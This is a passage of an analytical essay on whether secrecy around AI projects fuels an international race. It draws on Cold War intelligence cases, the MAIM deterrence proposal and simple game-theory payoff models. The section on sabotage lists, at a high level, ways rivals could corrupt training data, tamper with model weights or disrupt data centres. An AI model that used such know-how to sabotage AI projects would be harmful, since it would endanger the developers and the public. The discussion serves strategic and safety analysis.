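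The original decision is also hard to call a mistake, given what people knew. Even if a German bomb seemed unlikely, a government facing Hitler had reason to guard against one. The failure came later, when better information had little effect on the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after learning late in 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. Officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. But other scientists there could have drawn the same conclusion from what they already knew, and they stayed. German secrecy helped start the race, and the project's own momentum then seems to have kept it going.

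### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Allies' secrecy itself revealed their nuclear project to at least one outsider. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to start its own. This account comes from a review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

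He was right. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* records that the West had banned such papers after the war began. The silence was good evidence because physicists had until then published eagerly on fission. It was not conclusive, since the war had pulled many Soviet physicists away from nuclear research and could have done the same to Americans. But chance was an unlikely explanation for a whole field going quiet at once in a country that was not yet fighting when the papers stopped.

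His letter may not have changed much. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and according to the review, the letter probably would not have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had already obtained better evidence. An agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, also attributes the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear physics to secret reports.

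Even then, Stalin began only a small programme, in late 1942 and early 1943. An introduction to a wartime document at the Wilson Center describes the programme's scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, for more support. Beria worried that the British secrets might be disinformation. There were other reasons to go slowly, since uranium was scarce and the German army was deep inside the country. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

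This case supports only half of the usual account of secrecy and fear. Silence revealed that a project existed and led one well-placed scientist to demand a response, but his government began an all-out effort only after the Americans had publicly shown what they could do. On Holloway's reading, Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, and he didn't need to guess at hidden capabilities to believe that.

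### The missile gap

The best-documented Cold War overestimate was of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested one. Americans soon feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground.

Soviet missile tests were fairly easy to follow, but the Soviet Union hid how many missiles it had put into service and where. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection that the CIA published with declassified records, describes a country that barred Westerners from most of its territory and punished citizens who talked to them. Through most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no agents with access to the missile programme. In February 1960, American agencies approved the forecasts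 below, which the collection sets beside the numbers that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 were at least 35 times too high. Earlier forecasts had been worse in some respects. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500.

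Part of the error came from confusing what the Soviet Union could build with what it would build. According to the Arms Control Association, officials for years gave Congress figures for the largest force the Soviet Union could deploy, and people compared these with the force the United States planned to have. The Defense Department did not start presenting a probable Soviet force until January 1960. Analysts also assumed that a missile tested so steadily must be headed for wide deployment. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

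Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe in Soviet power. Secrecy alone therefore didn't cause the mistake, but it let him hide weakness behind a false claim of strength. A lagging AI project could try the same.

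Interests inside the United States also affected the estimates. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would get many of the new American missiles, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast 200, and the CIA's director chose 400. The agencies had much the same evidence. With so few facts, an organisation can pick the number that suits its budget and nobody can prove it wrong. Politicians could do the same, and Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

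The main difficulty was proving that the missiles were not there. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed no operational ones outside the test range. The Air Force replied that American spies and aircraft must be missing them. In June 1961 the agencies admitted that they couldn't tell whether the evidence was thin because Soviet security was good or because the force was small. As with the blanket secrecy rule in the Bayesian example, a country that hides everything looks the same with four missiles as with two hundred to anyone who relies on what it chooses to show.

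Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, partly solved this problem. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and calculated that a force of 500 would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories. Poor coverage could explain why nobody had found a particular launch site, but so large an effort should have left more traces than anyone had found.

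Better spying led the United States to lower its estimate. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) puts the new official estimate, from that September, at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Even the low end of the official range was more than double the true number.

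The United States was ahead from 1961 at the latest, and probably from 1959. Bird and Bird say that after the Soviet successes of 1957 it started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The search for Soviet missiles also led to the U-2 flight that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. The build-up continued even after the United States learned it was ahead, and by the late 1960s it had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

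Soviet secrecy seems to have been a necessary cause of the high missile estimates, though the boasts, the budgets and the election also contributed. The estimates collapsed within about a year of the first satellite photographs, which showed empty fields, even though the Air Force still had its interests and Khrushchev still had his reputation to protect.

### Secrecy can also produce low estimates

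In the late 1940s the United States knew little about the Soviet atomic programme. Many officials still thought a bomb was years away when the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A system for detecting distant explosions was only just ready, and Holloway thinks, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, that the test might have stayed secret without it.

The surprise affected the next estimate. Within months, supporters of a much more powerful hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, and President Truman approved the weapon's development in January 1950. Holloway writes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the programme's first test in August 1953, but assumed that the Soviet Union was working as hard as it could. This time the pessimists were closer to the truth, because the Soviet Union did have a serious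 programme. Reports from spies in the United States had helped to start it, although its scientists spent years on a design that could not work.

Iraq followed a similar pattern decades later. Allison and Herzog (2025) recall in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that international inspectors largely missed its secret nuclear programme until 1991. By 2003 American intelligence had made the opposite mistake and was confident that Iraq had weapons that did not exist. Two cases can't show that one error caused the other, but it would be natural for analysts who had missed a hidden programme to stop treating a lack of evidence as good news.

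Secrecy makes a rival's estimates less accurate, but they usually err high only when people are already frightened. In the late 1940s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward, which made them complacent about what they couldn't see. A Chinese government that thought little of American AI companies might be just as complacent about a security lockdown, but China's government seems unlikely to think little of them now.

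### A renounced weapon that a rival still feared

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because people in the programme believed the Americans were cheating.

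The United States had hidden very little, and it had announced its decision truthfully. But the treaty had no inspections, and American military laboratories went on studying dangerous germs to develop vaccines and other defences. To officials in Moscow, that work could look like a disguised weapons programme. Without inspections, the announcement was weak evidence, because a cheating government would have made the same one.

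Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, believed the United States had a secret programme of its own, despite twenty years of official statements to the contrary. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no such programme.

It is hard to know how much fear drove the Soviet decision. Participants have an obvious motive to say they thought the United States had a programme too, and the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since long before 1969. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the American potential to catch up as a reason for putting performance ahead of safety. That sounds more like fear of what the United States might do later than certainty about what it was doing. The case is decent evidence that a true statement can fail to reassure a rival, but weaker evidence that suspicion caused the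 programme.

### A hidden bomb without a race, and an open launch that started one

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them only in 1993. None of the country's neighbours tried to build a bomb in response.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was never completely secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from the Soviet Union and Western governments made South Africa abandon the site. Many governments suspected a weapons programme from then on, but they knew much less about how many bombs there were or whether they worked. Planners who assume the worst are expected to respond to such uncertainty with high estimates.

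South Africa's nuclear programme did not start an arms race because no rival had both the means and a strong reason to join one. Angola and Mozambique had good reason to fear South Africa, but they were poor countries at war and could not have afforded a nuclear programme. The Soviet Union could afford one, but it already had tens of thousands of warheads and so had little to lose by not responding. Secrecy leads to competition only when a rival is able to compete and stands to lose a great deal if it doesn't. The United States and China clearly meet both conditions in AI, so South Africa's experience gives little reason to expect them to avoid a race. It may be more relevant to smaller states, which could be alarmed by a closely guarded American or Chinese project but have no realistic way to respond.

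Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a more serious counter-example to the idea that openness prevents races. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957 and wanted everyone to know. Radio amateurs around the world could pick up its signal. A second satellite followed in November with a dog aboard.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (2009), the launch of Sputnik pushed the ballistic missile to the top of the Eisenhower administration's agenda, because a country that could put a satellite into orbit would eventually be able to deliver a nuclear warhead almost anywhere. Besides the weapons programmes, Bird and Bird mention new science and engineering studies and financial aid for college students. American Heritage argues that the United States was winning both the arms race and the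 early space race at the time, but public evidence had convinced Americans that they were losing.

The Sputnik launch showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many it had or how quickly it could make more. Americans took the launch as the least the Soviets could do, and secrecy left them with no evidence of an upper limit, so they came to believe in a missile gap. If the Soviet Union had invited foreigners to count its launchers in 1958, Sputnik would still have been a shock, but Americans would have found it much harder to believe in hundreds of Soviet missiles.

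Hiroshima affected Stalin in a similar way. Both cases count against the simple version of the proposal that an AI project should guard its methods and show what its systems can do, because a spectacular demonstration can cause the race that the project hoped to avoid. Disclosure is more likely to calm a rival if it also covers what the project lacks, which is much harder to demonstrate.

### How far weapons cases carry over to AI

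These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the missile gap because it was a dramatic mistake, while secret projects that frightened nobody leave little to study. The cases show that missing information can lead hostile states to wildly wrong estimates of each other, but not how often this happens.

Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear monitors concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which usually needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. The final assembly of a weapon can happen unnoticed in a small laboratory. An AI project similarly has a conspicuous stage, the building and powering of data centres, and a stage that outsiders can hardly see, in which researchers improve their methods and train models. By watching the data centres, a rival can learn who is able to run a crash programme, but much less about who is actually running one.

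However, data centres are more ambiguous than uranium plants. Only a few countries enrich uranium, and inspectors visit many of the plants. Companies all over the world build data centres for ordinary business, and the same building can serve customers one day and train a model the next. Proctor and Inlow could argue that there was no large missile force because the half a million construction workers needed to build it were absent. An analyst looking for signs of an AI crash programme today will find them everywhere, because the commercial AI industry produces the same signs.

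A rival would find it harder to measure an AI project's capabilities than to count missile launchers. Once satellites could photograph launchers, disputes over how many a state had were nearly over. No photograph can show how capable a model is. Someone would have to test it, and the tester would have to trust that it was the best model the project had.

In other ways a rival watching AI today is better off than the CIA was in 1958. AI companies want customers and investors, so they advertise their achievements and release new models often. Their employees change jobs, talk to journalists and post online. A foreign analyst can buy a subscription and test the released models, which gives her a recent minimum estimate of what the companies can do. Rivals would lose much of this information if governments took projects over or companies stopped selling their best systems. Lockdown at the upper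 rungs of the ladder would therefore move AI closer to the conditions that produced the missile gap.

Time may be the most important difference. The United States needed about four years, from 1957 to 1961, to find out that it was not behind in missiles. It could tolerate the wait, despite some expense and danger, because missiles took years to build and having a few more or fewer was not immediately decisive. If AI capability doubled every year, a rival's systems would become sixteen times as capable in the four years it took to correct a similar error. A government that feared progress at that speed or faster would have to decide whether to speed up its own work, spy on its rival or attack long before it had reliable evidence of the rival's position.

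## What a fearful rival can do: speed up, spy, sabotage or strike

Short of war, a government that fears a foreign AI project can speed up or hide its own work, steal from the foreign project or sabotage its computers. Bombing a data centre costs and risks far more than hiring engineers, so a government should consider it only if it expects the milder options to fail, and tight security around the foreign project can make some of them fail.

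### Racing harder

Speeding up takes chips, electricity, researchers and money. A large state can usually find more of these, and doing so gives nobody an excuse for war. It will prefer this option if it thinks it can still catch up, which is hard to judge when the leading state hides its progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, doubts that secrecy has much effect on how hard rivals race. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he writes that he used to expect announcements of AGI milestones to spur rivals on, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can with or without them. He guesses that companies announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and that the leaders of an AGI project will try to stay silent for longer. But he expects the Chinese government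 to find out anyway, much as Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He therefore thinks openness would give away little, and proposes several kinds of disclosure.

The Soviet example is stronger evidence for his claim that rivals will find out than for his claim that they will race regardless. Stalin had good reports about the bomb from 1941 but began a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues judged in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, China is not yet going as fast as it could, and a frightening discovery could make it speed up.

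In the forum post *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan compares two extreme, imaginary worlds to argue that better security encourages racing. In one, anybody can steal any model, so nobody gains profit or military advantage by training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. In the other, theft is impossible, so the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, which gives them all a huge incentive to race. Jordan infers that each improvement in security moves the real world a little closer to the second.

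Jordan also points out that, by his own argument, nobody should be investing much in AGI while several governments could steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely explanation is that a company keeps most of its business after a theft, because a spy agency that copies a chatbot doesn't compete for its customers. The argument is therefore weak for companies, which were racing long before they had good security. It is more plausible for a government that wants a military advantage, which a theft could wipe out. Jordan leaves misuse out of his comparison, and he accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

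### Hiding in return

A rival can respond to a lockdown by imposing its own, with vetting, censorship and guarded sites. A country whose companies win customers and influence by publishing their models could lose some of both. Its government might still choose a lockdown to prevent theft or to hide weakness, as Khrushchev hid the weakness of his missile force.

The rival might also want to protect its own project from attack. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the strategist Karl Mueller lists hiding AI facilities among the ways to make an attack on them look unlikely to succeed. But the first state then knows less about its rival too.

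Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that this uncertainty is the main danger. If nobody knows for a long time who is close to AGI, states could misjudge one another badly, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Most of the appeal of Kreps's proposal seems to come from the transparency. A fast race between two secret projects would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave less time to correct a mistake.

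### Espionage

A rival that can't catch up on its own can try to steal what it lacks. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Chinese theft of a leading American company's model weights was "quite plausible", because the two countries hack each other all the time. The rival needs good hackers or a disloyal employee at the company, and enough chips to run what it steals. Stealing is fairly low-risk for the rival, because governments expect espionage from one another and rarely go to war over it.

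Spies can also find out how far a project has got, which may calm a government as well as alarm it. Oleg Penkovsky's reports reassured Washington during the missile gap. But a laboratory can't easily block spies who want to steal its model weights without also blocking those who only want to learn what the models can do, since both begin by breaking into the same offices and networks. Security tight enough to stop theft will therefore tend to cut off one of the rival's best sources of reassurance.

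### The espionage-or-attack dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project to build superintelligence leads to trouble whether or not its security works. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and ask what those assumptions imply:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its capability would have to leap ahead too quickly for others to keep up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents.
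2. Governments know this, behave rationally and care above all about survival.
3. A government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence therefore faces a threat to its existence, and will take large risks to remove it.
4. If it can steal the rival's work, it keeps pace. The leader has then paid for a lead that it does not have.
5. If it can't steal the work, force becomes the remaining way to avoid defeat. It must also use force before the rival finishes, because a superintelligence that could still be deterred would not give a decisive advantage.

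Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might hold back. It might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might mislead the rival about its progress, but they think energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but that would require a very close race, without the safety margin that people give as a reason for getting ahead.

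Deception should not be dismissed so quickly, because a project that satellites can easily see could still hide whether it was two months or two years from success. This partial secrecy may be worse than complete secrecy. A rival that is unsure of the date has reason to move early, because risking war for little is better for it than striking too late and losing everything.

Failed theft also may not lead to force. A rival that can't steal could instead discover methods independently, negotiate or prepare to live with being behind. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. A trailing state could do the same. These options take time, but the first assumption is that there won't be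 much. The dilemma is therefore much more convincing for a sudden leap than for gradual progress.

A spy who fails to copy a project's weights may still learn how close the project is to building something dangerous. The rival can wait if the danger is years away, but if it learns that superintelligence is a month away, it also knows when to attack. Letting a rival see a project's capabilities therefore calms it only if the project is not close to anything dangerous.

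### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival can use sabotage to slow a project without bombing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that insiders or hackers could corrupt training data, tamper with weights, make chips fail more often or interfere with cooling and power. They compare this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The results of a large training run are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so the victim may mistake sabotage for bad luck, which is part of its appeal to the attacker. For the same reason, a nervous laboratory could blame a foreign government for its own bugs.

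Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are easy enough to deter any state from trying to dominate the rest. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being devastated in return. A state that rushes to build superintelligence threatens the others whether it keeps or loses control of the system, so they expect the others to disable the project before it is finished. Since every state can foresee this, none should start.

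The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe measures. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks against data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks come next, though the paper says they would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that governments agree on this ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a wider war, and that companies build large data centres far from cities.

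Under MAIM, a successful lockdown is a worry because rivals could no longer deter a state by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is impractical. Putting a huge data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could interfere during the years of construction. But even a rumour of such a site might cause alarm, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings not to build one, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

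The same paper recommends that developers protect their weights from terrorists and small hostile states. Its plan therefore requires security that keeps out criminals but that a great power can still breach, which is roughly RAND's level 3. A government seems unlikely to stop there deliberately once its advisers have told it that foreign spies could steal its best model.

### Why MAIM depends on seeing the other side

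MAIM requires a government to act on a forecast of what a rival's project will become, whereas under mutual assured destruction it responds to a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about getting the necessary information. They say that spying on most AI companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. But they also class monitoring rival projects and defining thresholds as "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended and without a final solution.

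Critics of MAIM worry about false alarms. Suppose that 5 out of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance. A foreign intelligence service correctly identifies 4 of them but also wrongly suspects 19 of the other 95 projects, so 19 of its 23 alarms are false and it still misses one real bid. Secrecy about capabilities makes both errors more likely. If the service demands stronger evidence before acting, it will sabotage fewer innocent projects but miss more dangerous ones.

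A project may also have to reassure its most suspicious rival, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if any single rival finds the project unacceptable. Even fully reassuring China, for example, might not prevent sabotage by Russia. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments for and against each part of the theory, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' projects, since it can't otherwise compete.

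Deterrence can also fail because rivals don't detect a project. If researchers found a much better training method and used it in a data centre that already served customers, outsiders might see nothing new until the system was finished. Rivals would then have had no chance to carry out their threat.

It is also unclear what would count as going too far. Hendrycks and colleagues worry especially about AI that improves AI with little human help, but that could develop gradually. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing the early stages of this, because AI agents do so much of the programming at AI companies. A state that treated such self-improvement as the limit could decide that its rivals had passed it some time ago. If it waited for clearer proof, it might have only weeks to respond.

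Defenders of MAIM could answer that a vague threat can still be useful, because a government that isn't sure what will provoke sabotage has a reason to be cautious and to show others what it is doing. That seems right for a government that wants to avoid conflict, but one that expects sabotage whatever it does has a stronger reason to build its facilities underground. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the idea that great powers should enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Assurance also has an information problem, since each side needs evidence that the other is showing restraint, but a mistake does not automatically lead to an attack.

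### Preventive attack

A preventive attack requires a target the attacker can find and reach, and some confidence that the damage will last. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, even though China had no bomb at the time.

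An attack on the United States or China today would be an attack on a nuclear power. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push states towards a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that neither country is likely to start such a war to stop activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not end the rival's programme. The newsletter Import AI drew the lesson from Burdette and Demelash's research that warning leaders about powerful AI could be dangerous if their disbelief is what keeps the peace.

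Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, argue that an attacker might use hacking, conventional missiles or, at worst, small nuclear weapons, and bet that its victim would not begin an all-out nuclear war over some data centres. The chance of keeping the fighting limited makes an attack more tempting. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

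An example with invented numbers shows how lockdown affects the choice. Suppose a government rates the harm of living under a rival with a decisive advantage at 100, nuclear war at 200 and lesser retaliation at 10. It thinks a strike has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war and would otherwise bring lesser retaliation, so the expected harm of striking is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 29. Covert sabotage carries a harm of 3 but has only a 30% chance of stopping the project. The government has time to try only one of the two. The table shows how likely it must think a decisive advantage is before a strike becomes its best choice.

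| Target | Chance that a strike stops the project | Strike is best above, if sabotage is possible | Strike is best above, if security rules out sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several ordinary data centres | 60% | 87% | 48% |
| One concentrated site | 90% | 43% | 32% |
| One deeply buried site | 30% | Never | 97% |

For the ordinary data centres, security against hackers and insiders lowers the threshold for a strike from 87% to 48%, because it removes the less drastic alternative. This is a milder version of Katzke and Futerman's dilemma, because good security reduces the evidence a rival needs to prefer an attack but doesn't make one inevitable.

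Concentrating a project makes it even easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security will probably mean gathering a project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues say the same of an American superintelligence project in the desert, which satellites could easily find. If a project also keeps only a few copies of its weights, to make them harder to steal, a successful strike will set it back for longer.

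A deeply buried site is the safest of the three once it is finished. During construction, it is as exposed as any other building site, and rivals can see that its owner intends to become invulnerable. A rival that intends to strike therefore has a strong reason to do so before the site is finished.

### Would AI really defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A trailing state has much less to fear if its nuclear weapons will still protect it. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, for reasons he gives in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker could not test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces under real conditions, and the plan would have to work almost perfectly the first time. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their controls off computer networks and find other ways to deliver them. Perfect missile defence would face similar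 difficulties. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If Fearon is right, Katzke and Futerman's first assumption is false and the dilemma is much weaker. But leaders act on their beliefs, as Mueller points out, and a rival's secrecy can leave a state wondering whether someone has found its submarines, even when no one has. Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel that it must strike first.

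Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack, which are to make it unlikely to succeed, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival. Lockdown makes an attack less likely to succeed but can make reassurance harder, since a hidden facility is safer from missiles but leaves a rival less sure of what happens inside. The threat of retaliation is a doubtful substitute when the attack is a hack or an assassination that the victim can't confidently trace.

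War is costly, so two rational states should prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. In 1995, Fearon gave two main reasons why they might fail to reach one: each has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises. Delaney applies this theory to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and finds a significant risk of war, mostly for the second reason.

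Suppose two equal rivals are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting now, so either would accept a reliable offer of 40. But if one will soon be strong enough to leave the other with 5, the other has little reason to trust an offer of 40 and does better by fighting now.

Secrecy worsens the information problem, and openness would help with it, but openness doesn't by itself make promises credible. Rivals would still have a reason to attack a completely transparent project that was on its way to a decisive advantage.

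### What happened in 43 simulated races

Nobody has observed a real race to superintelligence, so some researchers use games to study one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, from between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years, and in it a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their choices before seeing one another's, and they may keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

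Theft of model weights or methods was among the most common events in the games, and it often surprised its victims near the end. One bloc often led in AI while the other led in hacking, so a successful theft could change who was ahead in a single turn. In "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. When teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often cheated.

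The facilitators became more worried about war. They think a trailing state will feel entitled to attack unless a treaty guarantees that it will stay independent after the leader succeeds. In their typical example, China learns of an American company's project from published research or by hacking, and launches a cyberattack to stop it. The China player attacks because it knows what the leader is doing, which fits Delaney's argument about promises better than the idea that ignorance causes such attacks.

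These results are only suggestive. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what the players' actions achieved, and wrote up their own impressions. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players lived in Europe or North America, and many worked on AI risk or were training to, so the players representing the Chinese government were usually a few Westerners guessing how it would act. The rules made AI progress fast and rewarded winning, and a player who starts a war in the last turn doesn't have to play through the consequences. The researchers did not count how often the runner-up attacked, although Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that it happened regularly.

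No one ran the game both with and without lockdown to compare the results, either. The nearest thing to evidence is the facilitators' impression that building up armies and missiles destabilised games less than building up the ability to hack. They suggest this was because teams had to build armies in public but could prepare cyberattacks in secret. Another possible reason is that players thought hacking broke fewer rules, so they were more willing to do it.

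## What formal models of technology races say about hidden progress

A mathematical model of a technology race can isolate the effect of secrecy in a way that history can't, since nobody can rerun the Cold War with Soviet launch sites open to inspection. The modeler specifies what each side wants and can do, changes only what each side knows, and works out how sensible players would respond. The numbers in these models are invented, so the models can't measure how dangerous secrecy is, but they do show which assumptions an argument about secrecy depends on. Under some of those assumptions, openness makes a race more dangerous.

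### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman put numbers on their trust dilemma. Two states each decide whether to hold back from superintelligence or race to build it. The table gives the payoff to one of them. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but their argument only works in this order.)

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
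| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, about 11%, so a government could do best by holding back even if it thought its rival was probably racing.

Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect. They expect the checks mainly to create some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other keep its word. They have less faith in promises alone, because no realistic penalty would deter a state from breaking one if it thought its survival was at stake.

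As in the Stag Hunt, though, the more a state stands to lose by trusting wrongly, the surer it must be of its rival's restraint before holding back. The confidence it needs equals that loss (here 1 − 0 = 1) divided by the sum of the loss and what the state gains by joining a rival's restraint instead of exploiting it (10 − 2 = 8), which gives about 11%. Katzke and Futerman assume that being at a rival's mercy is about the worst thing that can happen to a state, yet in the table it is only one point worse than a mutual race. They could defend this, since they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. But a government that thought it could survive a race would rate being left behind much lower. If it rated that outcome −10 instead of 0, it would need to be 58% sure of its rival before holding back.

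Secrecy starts a race only when the confidence a rival needs in order to hold back is more than it would have under secrecy but less than it would have under openness. In the earlier Bayesian example, a laboratory's silence left a rival 56% sure that the laboratory had a crash programme, and so 44% sure that it did not. If the laboratory kept publishing, the rival was 94% sure that it had no such programme. A government with the 11% threshold will hold back in both cases, so the silence does no harm. A government with the 58% threshold will hold back if the laboratory publishes but race if the laboratory goes quiet.

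Katzke and Futerman give another example in which a race depends on an estimate of hidden progress. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. The United States will choose to build. But the 20% is a guess about a foreign project, and if good information lowered it below 10%, the United States would refrain without any change in its values.

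If the payoff for racing alone is changed from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better by two points if the other state holds back and by one if it races, so trust doesn't help.

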